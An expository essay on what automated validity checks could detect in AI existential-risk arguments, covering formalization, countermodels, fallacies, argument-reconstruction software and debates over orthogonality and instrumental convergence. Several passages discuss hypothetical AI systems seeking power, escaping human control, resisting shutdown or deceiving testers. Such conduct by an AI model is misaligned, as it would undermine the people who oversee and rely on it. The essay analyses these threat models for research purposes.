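# Which errors in AI risk arguments a logical validity check could catch

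## What a validity check tests

An AI risk argument argues for or against the view that artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In an early example from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Philosophers and computer scientists have since written longer versions, and critics have found fault with many of them. Some critics object that the conclusion does not follow from the reasons given, while others accept that it follows but reject one of the reasons.

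Computers can test whether one statement follows from others, but they cannot work out by logic alone whether governments would ever agree to ban a profitable technology, or what goals a future machine would have. How useful such a test could be therefore depends on how often flawed AI risk arguments fail because of their logic rather than a premise.

### Validity and soundness

In logic an argument consists of premises, which are statements that give evidence, and a conclusion, which they support. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, a teaching page, separates deductive arguments, whose authors mean the premises to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose authors mean them only to lend it some support. A very short deductive argument about AI comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*:

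1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. A valid argument can still have absurd premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are items made of gold, that all items made of gold are time-travel devices, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. An unsound argument doesn't show whether its conclusion is true or false, because a true conclusion can have a bad argument behind it.

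Since the argument about powerful AI is valid, anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues therefore organise their paper around four "survival stories", in each of which one premise fails. The first premise fails if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity or if people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Svarc attacks the support for the second premise, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues never establish that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with people.

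Longer arguments attract the same sort of criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as six claims: (1) powerful, goal-directed AI will become feasible by 2070; (2) there will be strong incentives to build it; (3) systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some flawed systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity; and (6) such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that some critics doubt the technology will be feasible by 2070, some question what "disempowerment" would amount to, and a few deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad challenges the support for the third and fourth claims.

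*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) states two more premises that are common in this literature. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The orthogonality thesis, which the paper takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

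### From a text to a verdict

A validity check mechanically tests whether a conclusion follows from premises when both are written in a formal language. Published arguments are in English and run to many pages, so a person or a language model must first extract the premises and conclusion and translate them into the formal language.

The first step is to reconstruct the argument by listing its premises and conclusion explicitly. This involves more choice than one might expect. For example, Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the earlier ones, whereas Thorstad restates them as free-standing claims and notes the change. The change is harmless for Thorstad's purposes, but a validity check on the altered list would test a slightly different argument from Carlsmith's.

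The next step, formalization, is to rewrite the list in logical symbols. A statement's logical form is what remains when letters replace its content words and only words such as "all", "not" and "if" stay. Logicians use artificial languages to show this form because ordinary grammar is a poor guide to it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can infer that Tony is a tiger from "Tony is a ferocious tiger", but we can't infer that Clinton is a duck from "Clinton is a lame duck". For the two-premise argument, let P stand for "AI systems become extremely powerful" and D for "AI systems destroy humanity". The premises are P and P → D (if P, then D), and the conclusion is D.

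The computer looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In such a case, P must be true because it is a premise, and D must be false because it is the conclusion. But the second premise, P → D, is false whenever P is true and D is false, so no such case exists, and the program reports a proof. Suppose instead that someone had written the second premise backwards, as "if AI systems destroy humanity, they will have become extremely powerful", or D → P. The search would then find a case in which P is true and D is false, that is, a world with extremely powerful AI systems and living people. A case like this, where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, is called a countermodel.

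Philosophers often construct countermodels by hand. Thorstad, for example, gives one for a common step in arguments about AI, from "power would help an agent reach almost any goal" to "most intelligent agents will pursue power". Money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

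Software can carry out the whole sequence. Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, built a system that uses a language model for the translation and a solver, a program that tests whether a formula can be true, for the logic. In one of their inputs, a speaker has met a single tall man with a love of cheese and concludes that all tall people like it. The language model split this into a claim and an inference from it, picked out the things and properties involved, and added the background knowledge that loving and liking amount to the same here. Leaving that background aside, the result was

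∃x (Tall(x) ∧ Love(x, cheese)) ⇒ ∀y (Tall(y) ⇒ Like(y, cheese)),

or "if some tall person loves cheese, then every tall person likes cheese". The system passed the negation of the full formula to the solver, which found a way to make it true. A language model then put the countermodel into English: John is tall and likes cheese, Jane is tall, and nothing requires Jane to like cheese.

### How to read the result

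A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but not that the premises are true or that the symbols capture what the author meant. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon shows a program "proving" that a desert bank stands next to a river. Validity is also weak evidence that the original author reasoned well when the analyst has searched for a valid version of the argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do this in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020), which uses provers to analyse debates about climate engineering. Following a principle of charity, they look for the formalization that makes an argument valid with a small and consistent set of assumptions. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) similarly describes a method in which analysts judge a translation partly by whether the whole argument comes out valid. This seems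 a sensible way to read people, but it mostly yields a list of the premises that the author needs.

It is also easy to read too much into a countermodel. Translating the two-premise argument with a single letter for each sentence gives "A, B, therefore C". This translation drops the "if", so the computer finds a countermodel (A and B true, C false) even though the argument is valid. The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1981 that every valid argument also fits some invalid form, so matching an invalid form does not prove an argument invalid (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fallacies*). A countermodel therefore shows that the formalized conclusion does not follow from the formalized premises. Whether it also shows an error by the author depends on how faithful the translation is and on what the author left unsaid, and an added premise can make any argument valid.

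The results of Lalwani and colleagues give some idea of how often this goes wrong. They tested their system on equal numbers of fallacies and valid sentences. With GPT-4o doing the translation, the system caught 82% of the fallacies in their main collection, but the published precision of 76% implies that it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the valid sentences. With a much smaller model, Llama-7B, it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them. Current models should translate better than these older ones, but part of the difficulty lies in the sentences themselves. In one valid example, the premise is that a boy is jumping on a skateboard and the conclusion is that he is doing a skateboarding trick, which follows only with background knowledge that people don't bother to state. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think that missing premises are even more common in real-life debates than in philosophers'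 arguments.

Sometimes the computer gives no answer. This need never happen with simple letters such as P and D, since there are only finitely many combinations of true and false to try. Once the language includes "every" and "some", no program can settle every case. Suppose that every AI system builds one more capable than itself, and that if one system is more capable than a second, and the second more capable than a third, then the first is more capable than the third. It does not follow that some system is more capable than itself, but the only cases where the premises are true and that conclusion is false contain infinitely many systems. A program that checks only finite cases will never find one, and a prover may go on looking for a proof until its time runs out. The lack of an answer is therefore not evidence for or against the argument. Graydon quotes a group of security researchers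 who noted that a richer logic can express more of an argument, but makes reasoning slower and may bring problems of decidability, meaning that no program is certain to reach a verdict.

Deductive standards may not suit these arguments at all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to treat them as aiming at plausibility, not proof. A countermodel in which things turn out well does not refute an author who says only that catastrophe is plausible. One can usually make such an argument valid by rewriting it, but the uncertainty then moves into a premise. Graydon gives an example from safety engineering. The argument "we looked for hazards properly, and we manage every hazard we found, so we manage every hazard" becomes valid if the first premise changes to "we found every hazard", but the change makes nobody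 safer.

If an argument is valid, the doubt about its conclusion can be no greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises. If someone gives each premise of the two-premise argument an 80% chance of being true, the doubts add up to 40%, so the conclusion must have at least a 60% chance of being true. This minimum falls quickly as premises are added. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% confidence in the claim at the top.

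### Formal and informal fallacies

Textbooks divide mistakes in reasoning into formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw that remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the content words. The backwards premise above led to a formal fallacy called affirming the consequent. To recognise an informal fallacy, a reader needs to know what the words mean or what the argument is for. The standard example is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Catalogues contain far more informal fallacies than formal ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists 231 names and notes that very few of them are formal. These counts don't measure how often people make each mistake.

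The division between formal and informal fallacies does not quite match what a computer could catch. Begging the question, in which an argument assumes its own conclusion, is the awkward case. A textbook by T. Edward Damer, which Graydon follows, lists it among eight formal fallacies. Irving Copi's influential *Introduction to Logic* lists it among the informal ones, though Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, adds that the first edition of 1953 omitted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, because the conclusion does follow, as any statement follows from itself. Damer's classification is also reasonable, since a conclusion that literally reappears among the premises is visible in the symbols. A plain validity check passes such an argument however the fault is classified. Equivocation can pass too, and Barrett and colleagues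 warn that both faults can survive in a safety case that uses only the two simplest rules of inference.

An older scheme, published by the logician Richard Whately in 1826, does better. It separates purely logical fallacies, which break a rule of form, from "semi-logical" ones, where the reasoning fails but only someone who knows what the words mean can see it. Whately classed unduly assumed premises and irrelevant conclusions separately, as faults outside logic. Copi later grouped the semi-logical fallacies with the informal ones, so the informal list now mixes failures of logic with valid arguments that have other faults.

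### What it takes to find an error

To judge a validity check, it is useful to sort errors into three groups, a division close to Whately's. An error is "caught by form" if the check finds it on its own, "caught with help" if finding it takes an added test or a judgement about meaning, and "not caught" if the check can't find it even with that help.

| Class | Invented example | What the prover returns |
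|---|---|---|
| Caught by form | Every dangerous AI system is highly capable, and this one is highly capable, so it is dangerous. | A countermodel: a capable system that is harmless |
| Caught with help | A model is a mathematical function, and no mathematical function can hurt anyone, so the model steering this car cannot hurt anyone. | A proof, until a reader notices that "model" means a formula in one place and a running machine in another, and gives it two symbols |
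| Not caught | Every AI system that learns from human writing shares human values, and this one learned from human writing, so it shares human values. | A proof, whatever AI systems are really like |

Begging the question goes in the middle row. A program can flag a premise that repeats the conclusion word for word, but that test is separate from the validity check. If the premise rewords the conclusion, a reader also has to recognize that the two sentences mean the same thing.

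The bottom row covers disputed premises, which may still be true. Critics often show only that nobody has supported a premise well enough. Thorstad, for example, concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

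## When a mistake is bad logic and when it is a missing premise

Whether a flaw counts as a formal error or a disputed premise depends partly on how a reader writes the argument down. Thorstad attacked the step from "power would help an agent reach almost any goal" to "most intelligent agents will pursue power". As written, the step is invalid, and Thorstad's refusal to rob banks is a counterexample. If we add the premise "if power would help an agent reach almost any goal, then most intelligent agents will pursue power", the step becomes valid, and the bank example becomes a reason to doubt the new premise. The objection is equally strong in both versions, but a validity check would catch the flaw only in the first.

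### The repair formula

This repair works on every invalid argument. If the premises are P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ and the conclusion is C, the added premise is

(P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) → C,

or "if all these premises hold, so does the conclusion". Joining the original premises with "and" gives the left-hand side. The rule called modus ponens, which allows the step from "if A then B" and A to B, then gives C. A premise that someone adds for this purpose is a bridging premise.

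The bridging premise is false in exactly the countermodels of the original argument. So for someone who already accepts P₁ to Pₙ, believing the bridging premise amounts to believing C. The bare formula can't persuade anyone who wasn't already persuaded, but it gives the two sides a definite sentence to argue about.

Readers usually fill the gap in an argument with a premise that says more than the argument needs to be valid. Krabbe's *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* gives the example of someone who argues that since it is raining, we won't go out. This is invalid as stated, because people can go out in the rain. A charitable reader adds the premise that we never go out when it rains. That premise also covers other days, so anyone can check it against what happened on them.

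The case for such charity is that speakers leave out what their listeners can easily supply. The philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, that people in conversation try to be helpful, gives a starting point for working out what they left out. Massey called supplying the missing premise the "enthymematic ploy", after "enthymeme", the traditional name for an argument with an unstated premise. Krabbe considers the ploy reasonable up to a point, but observes that even moderately charitable readers are strongly drawn to a valid version of the argument, and the author then escapes the charge of bad logic.

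A validity check that never allows missing premises to be added will reject some inferences that ordinary speakers accept. Lampert and Baumgartner, in *The Problem of Validity Proofs*, discuss the argument "Daryl is a mother, therefore Daryl is a woman". If M stands for "is a mother" and W for "is a woman", a prover finds a countermodel because nothing in the formalization connects M to W. Adding ∀x(M(x) → W(x)), or "every mother is a woman", makes the argument valid. But a theory of formalization by the philosopher Georg Brun, which Lampert and Baumgartner examine, requires translations to stay close to the original wording, and this rules out the extra premise. Brun's aim is coherent: he wants to distinguish arguments that are valid because of their form from those that are valid because of what their words mean. But Lampert and Baumgartner argue that his theory can leave even some formally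 valid arguments without a valid translation.

In Brun's theory, we also test whether a translation is correct by asking whether the inferences it allows seem valid to an informed reader, so the formal check depends on the kind of judgement it was supposed to replace.

### A seven-day shutdown

Safety engineers sometimes add bridging premises on purpose. Barrett and colleagues sketch part of a safety case, with invented details, for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. One step is the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. This rests on three sub-claims about incident monitoring, revising the safety case and emergency protocols.

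All three sub-claims could be true while the system is still running on day eight. For example, the monitoring team might finish on time and then wait a week for a manager to approve the next stage. Barrett and colleagues rule out such waits with a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. They then join the sub-claims with "and" and derive the seven-day claim by modus ponens.

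The side-claim as worded isn't an if–then statement, so modus ponens doesn't yet apply to it. A person preparing the argument for a prover would have to write "if the three sub-claims hold, the system will be offline within seven days" and treat the absence of delays as the reason to believe this. The change is small, but even this example, which was designed to show good practice, needs it.

A reviewer who suspects that approvals take a week can now challenge the side-claim directly. Further down, the sub-claim about emergency protocols rests on a successful test and on another side-claim, that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues add contrary evidence to the sketch, that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. If that is right, the seven-day claim may well fail even though the inference to it is valid.

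They advise using only modus ponens and conjunction introduction, which allows the step from A and B separately to "A and B", for the deductive steps. Rules this simple are rarely misapplied, but they warn that an argument can still be equivocal or circular. In the same case, suppose "offline" means closed to the public in the emergency protocol but switched off everywhere in the seven-day claim. If the translator uses one symbol for both, the proof is still formally valid. Or suppose the only reason anyone offers for the side-claim is that the system will surely be offline within a week. The argument still uses modus ponens correctly, but its support is circular.

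### Massey's asymmetry thesis

A critic might still hope to prove an argument invalid as published, before anyone repairs it. Massey thought this was almost never possible. In a 1975 paper, *Are There Any Good Arguments That Bad Arguments Are Bad?*, he wrote that "our ability to prove validity totally eclipses our ability to show invalidity". His claim later became known as the asymmetry thesis, and Bowles (1999) quotes the passage in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*.

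Botting (2014) explains in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad* that an argument is valid if it fits at least one valid form, so a single good formalization in such a form is enough to show that it is valid. To prove an argument invalid by its form, a critic would have to show that no correct translation makes it valid. There may be infinitely many translations, and even if there are not, the critic can't be sure that nobody will devise a new system of logic in which the argument is valid.

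A valid argument can fail a validity check because its translation into logic leaves out structure the argument depends on. "I took a walk by the river, so I took a walk" is obviously valid, but a simple translation represents "took a walk by the river" and "took a walk" with two unrelated symbols, so a prover finds a countermodel. Logicians lacked a translation that showed the argument was valid until the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed reading such sentences as being about events. On his reading, the premise is that there was an event that was a walk, that I took, and that happened by the river. Dropping the last part gives the conclusion.

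Massey's most striking example fits the pattern of affirming the consequent:

1. If something has been created by God, then everything has been created by God.
2. Everything has been created by God.
3. Therefore, something has been created by God.

The conclusion follows from the second premise alone, provided that at least one thing exists, as standard logic assumes. García, in *Are there valid instances of the fallacy of affirmation of the consequent?*, calls the example a trick, because the first premise isn't needed for the conclusion and so the argument isn't a genuine case of the fallacy. That seems a fair complaint, and nobody would be fooled by such an argument in practice. But García concedes in a footnote that the argument is valid on the standard assumption, and its validity is enough for Massey's point.

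Massey did allow one way to prove an argument invalid, which is to show that its premises are actually true and its conclusion false. This is little help with AI risk arguments because most of them are about the future. Nobody can yet observe whether AI systems will destroy humanity, so a critic who wants to show that this conclusion doesn't follow has to use an imagined case.

Krabbe replies to Massey that imagined cases are enough to show that an argument is invalid. Massey had discussed another argument that affirms the consequent: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not; therefore Harrisburg is. Everything in it is true, so Massey's own method can't show that it is invalid. But if Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. This case doesn't depend on any choice of symbols, because the words keep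 their ordinary meanings. According to Corcoran and Wood (1980), in *Boole's Criteria for Validity and Invalidity*, Aristotle already recognised the use of such countermodels to show that a conclusion does not follow.

This reply seems right, and it implies that anyone using a prover needs to put each countermodel back into words. The countermodel counts against the original argument only if the reader recognises something that could happen. In another of Krabbe's examples, someone argues that their parents are coming if it doesn't rain, that it doesn't rain, and that their father is therefore coming. If a single letter stands for each sentence, the prover finds a countermodel in which "my parents are coming" is true and "my father is coming" is false. That case is impossible given what the sentences mean, so the countermodel doesn't count against the original argument.

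In debates about AI, people may also disagree about whether a countermodel describes something possible. Suppose a critic's countermodel contains a superintelligent system that has no interest in staying switched on. Someone who thinks any capable agent would want to keep running will reply that such a system is impossible. Krabbe accepts that ideas about what is possible vary with context and change over time. The prover can supply the countermodel, but the two sides may then return to their original disagreement about AI.

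Others have replied by looking for forms that do guarantee invalidity. Bowles credits Gary Iseminger with "p or not-p, therefore q and not-q", whose premise is always true and whose conclusion is always false. Botting accepts the example but notes that the ordinary formal fallacies don't look like this. He takes the more modest view that "This argument has an invalid form, so it is invalid" can be a good argument even though it isn't deductively valid. On that view, a countermodel gives a reason to suspect an error, which the author can answer with a better translation.

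Many philosophers no longer demand formal proof that an argument is fallacious. Govier, in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, traces that demand to formal logicians such as Massey and observes that a nonformal approach to fallacies has since become standard. Krabbe concludes that a critic can show that an opponent has committed a formal fallacy, but "only if she lets us", since at some point the opponent has to stop quibbling about how her argument is translated into formal logic.

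### Arguments that aim only at probability

Some arguments fail a validity check although nothing is wrong with them. Bowles gives the example of arguing that this logic paper is too long because most logic papers are. The conclusion is probable but could be false, because this paper might be one of the short ones. Standard first-order logic has only "every" and "some", so it can't express "most", but the argument is still invalid in a richer logic that can.

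If "few" replaces "most", the conclusion becomes improbable, and if "some" replaces it, the premise gives almost no information about this paper. All three versions are invalid, so the check can't distinguish a probable conclusion from an improbable one. This is a serious limitation because much of the evidence about AI comes from tests on particular systems. The argument "This model deceived its testers in most trials, so it will probably deceive users" may be strong or weak depending on how closely the trials resemble ordinary use, which can't be determined from its logical form.

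Barrett and colleagues deal with the problem by holding the two kinds of step to different standards. Deductive steps must be valid, and inductive steps must reach a threshold of probability or credibility that the analyst fixes in advance. To judge how much a piece of evidence E supports a claim C, they mention several measures, of which the simplest is

P(C | E) − P(C),

the probability of the claim given the evidence minus its probability before. If a successful drill raises confidence in an emergency protocol from 60% to 90%, the drill contributed 30 percentage points. If confidence was already 88%, it contributed two. The final figure is 90% either way, which is why they look at the change as well as the result.

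Repairing an argument by adding a bridging premise does not change how doubtful the conclusion is. If the original premises are certain and make the conclusion 90% likely, the bridging premise is also 90% likely.

An author accused of bad logic can therefore answer that the argument was never meant to be deductive. Krabbe would accept this defence at once, but the author may then have to add "probably" or "presumably" to the conclusion. In AI risk arguments this can be a large concession. A writer who said that AI *will* escape human control, and then says only that it "may well" after a critic produces a countermodel, has given up part of the conclusion.

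### Software that repairs before it checks

Reconstruction software can make these choices without a reader noticing. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. The older one, AAR, was designed for reviewers' criticisms of papers at AI conferences. As in the system of Lalwani and colleagues, a language model supplies unstated premises and translates the argument so that a solver can test it. If the conclusion doesn't follow, AAR has the model produce new versions until the argument is valid and a second test finds it faithful to the text.

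In the trials by Ryu and colleagues, every AAR reconstruction was valid, while simply prompting various language models for a reconstruction produced a valid one between 39% and 81% of the time. But AAR was not more accurate. It often turned inductive arguments into deductive ones, and a language model that compared its output with that of the newer system, GAAR, judged AAR's better in only 21% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A perfect validity score from a system like this is very little evidence that the original authors' arguments were valid, because the loop keeps running until it finds a valid version.

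GAAR also uses the repair formula. It prompts the language model to add a premise of the form "if this evidence holds, then the generalization is true" to inductive arguments, and to add similar premises to analogies and inferences to the best explanation. Ryu and colleagues used it to produce 2,850 reconstructions, which averaged about eight premises each. About 41% of the premises were implicit ones that the software had supplied.

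One of GAAR's worked examples argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being. In GAAR's first stage, a language model looks for fallacies, and it labelled this argument a false equivalence. The next stage added a general premise about all practices that prevent such development. The solver found the resulting argument valid, but the faithfulness test rejected it because the premise would also cover abstinence, which the argument's author plainly didn't have in mind. The second attempt used a narrower premise: if the two practices are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This version passed every test. Someone who rejects the comparison would now be disputing a premise of a valid argument.

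Ryu and colleagues recognised that a system built this way can't represent formal fallacies faithfully, so they gave GAAR a separate route for them. If the language model detects a formal fallacy at the start, the argument skips the validity test and stays invalid. On arguments into which they had asked GPT-5.2 to insert formal fallacies, the version with this route won 74% of comparisons against the version without it, again leaving out ties. But on this route the language model finds the formal error without the solver's help.

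A human expert checked 209 of the translations into logic and found 207 correct. The harder decisions came before translation, when the language model chose which premises to supply. To count the errors in the original texts, an investigator would need to keep the first reconstruction and record every premise the software added afterwards.

### How much repair to allow

Anyone counting the formal errors in published AI risk arguments has to limit which missing premises they supply. Adding a premise can make any argument valid, so without a limit the count would be zero. But if they supplied none, most arguments in ordinary English would count as errors, because people leave so much unsaid. Counting under two rules, one demanding of critics and one generous to them, gives a range.

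**Strict coding** calls a step a formal error only if the text neither states, implies nor defends the bridging premise that would make the step valid. The word "therefore" is not enough to imply the premise "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion". If it were, no step would count as a formal error. The text has to contain some other sign of a bridging premise, such as an example that relies on it.

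Under **lenient coding**, a step counts as a formal error if any critic has said in print that its conclusion doesn't follow, even if the author defends the missing premise later in the text.

Suppose an author writes that power helps with almost any goal and concludes that advanced AI systems will seek it, and a critic replies in print that this doesn't follow. Under lenient coding, that reply is enough to count the step as a formal error, but under strict coding someone has to read the rest of the text first. If the author argues elsewhere that training will favour systems that use any effective means to their goals, the critic is disputing a premise. If the author offers nothing to connect the usefulness of power to its pursuit, the step is a formal error under both rules.

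## Words used in two senses

Aristotle described equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, around 350 BCE. Whether a prover detects it depends on how many symbols someone assigns to the word before running the prover.

### The Desert Bank

Graydon shows this with three lines of Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by searching for proofs. The lines state that the Desert Bank is a bank, that a bank is adjacent to a river, and that if X is a Z and a Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y. To decide whether the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, the program searches for a Z that connects the two. The name `bank` appears in both of the first two lines, so it can serve as Z, and the program reports a proof.

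If the programmer had written `money_bank` in the first line and `river_bank` in the second, and left the third unchanged, no Z would connect the Desert Bank to a river, and the search would fail. A branch office in a desert town is an obvious countermodel. Adding the premise that every money bank is a riverbank would restore the proof, but nobody would accept that premise. The rule of inference is the same in both versions, so only the programmer's choice of names determines whether the error is caught.

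Software could split words automatically, by giving each occurrence of a repeated word its own symbol and running the prover again. But this also makes valid arguments fail. For example, "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" no longer imply that Socrates is mortal if "man" has a different symbol in each premise. The test does produce a list of the words an argument depends on, with a bridging premise for each word that its occurrences mean the same thing. Someone who knows the subject then has to check those premises, so equivocation counts as "caught with help".

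### "Intelligence" in the argument for existential risk

Müller and Cannon think that a well-known argument for AI risk has the same fault as the Desert Bank program. Drawing on Good, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they reconstruct it from the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
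3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They believe both premises, each on its most charitable reading. Their complaint is that the two readings give "intelligence" different meanings.

In the singularity claim, they argue, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Much AI research uses this second sense. A designer supplies an objective, the system optimises for it, and the objective stays the same however good the system becomes.

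A prover would reject the argument as listed even if "intelligence" had the same meaning throughout, because neither premise mentions existential risk. The two philosophers supplied the missing premise when they discussed the paper online: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.

Let x range over the AI designs that people might realistically build. Super(x) means that systems of design x would be superintelligent, Uncontrolled(x) that they would be out of human control, and AnyGoal(x) that they could have any goal. The second version replaces Super with General or Instrumental, depending on which kind of superintelligence is meant.

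| | One sense | Two senses |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity claim | ∃x (Super(x) ∧ Uncontrolled(x)) | ∃x (General(x) ∧ Uncontrolled(x)) |
| Orthogonality thesis | ∀x (Super(x) → AnyGoal(x)) | ∀x (Instrumental(x) → AnyGoal(x)) |
| Added premise | ∃x (Uncontrolled(x) ∧ AnyGoal(x)) → Risk | The same |
| Conclusion | Risk | Risk |
| Result | A proof | A countermodel |

The proof is short if "intelligence" has the same sense throughout. The singularity claim supplies an uncontrolled superintelligent design, the orthogonality thesis implies that this design could have any goals, and the added premise gives the risk. The proof fails if the word has two senses, because the orthogonality thesis then doesn't apply to that design.

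The countermodel isn't yet a good one, though. It contains a design with general superintelligence but without the instrumental kind, and a mind that beats humans at almost everything would surely beat them at choosing means to ends. If we add ∀x (General(x) → Instrumental(x)), the proof comes back. Müller and Cannon anticipate this. They find it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they reply that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part. In symbols, their version of the thesis has to leave out general reasoners:

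∀x ((Instrumental(x) ∧ ¬General(x)) → AnyGoal(x)).

This time the countermodel is worth taking seriously. It describes an AI system beyond human control that thinks about its goals and could not keep a murderous one. The premise ∀x (General(x) → AnyGoal(x)), or "generally superintelligent systems could have any goals", would rule out this countermodel. The charge of invalidity therefore depends on whether that premise is true.

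### One sense throughout

Müller and Cannon doubt that a system that outthinks humans would be stuck with its original goal, because people can reflect on theirs. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and take up something else, and such a system should be able to do the same. They consider four possible objections: the system might be unable to reflect on its goals, might not bother to, might reflect but never revise them, or might revise them but fail to act on the result. Humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly, so anyone who thinks a superior mind would not do so needs a substantial argument.

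The other option is to use the instrumental sense in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, but question whether it could become an existential risk. Superhuman Go programs already exist and threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. In the usual story, a chess computer works out that it would win more often with extra computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans in the way. To work this out, it has to look beyond chess moves to its wider situation. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. If the computer can widen its view as a general does, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether chess matters.

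They illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program and fourteen thoughts it might have. Arguments for AI risk assume that the program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. On their reading, the same arguments assume that the program can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They consider this division arbitrary.

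Two extra assumptions might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a system reflecting on its goals would have nothing to discover. The paper objects that nobody who warns of AI risk has openly stated and justified this assumption. The second is that a system might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. According to the paper, this assumption raises hard questions and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Most replies to the paper defend something close to this second assumption.

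### Why a system might keep its goals

The mathematician Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, since humans can, and might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its current goal. If a system with the goal of making paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems, it will judge the switch by which goal leads to more paperclips, and so will usually keep the goal it has.

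A paperclip maximiser would rewrite its own goal in some situations. Suppose a more powerful system can read the maximiser's source code, threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this against a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. These cases don't refute a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the word *orthogonal* also suggests "uncorrelated" to many readers, which would be a much stronger claim.

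Häggström also argues that the Go example relies on two ambiguous words, even though the paper it comes from accuses others of equivocation. "Accessible" could mean that the program can consider a thought, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. In the first sense, all fourteen thoughts are accessible to a superintelligence. In the second, more intelligence makes false thoughts, such as the thought that the moon is green cheese, less accessible. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the program is right to reject the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal.

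His defence fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He admits that part of his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He responds by treating the conclusion as a claim about probability, so that some risk remains unless the Tall Order is certain. Any chance above zero would satisfy that claim, but he estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%.

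Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. It could also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Dung compares it to someone who wants their football team to win. Changing that goal might lead them to join the opposing team, which would be a bad idea by the standard of their current goal.

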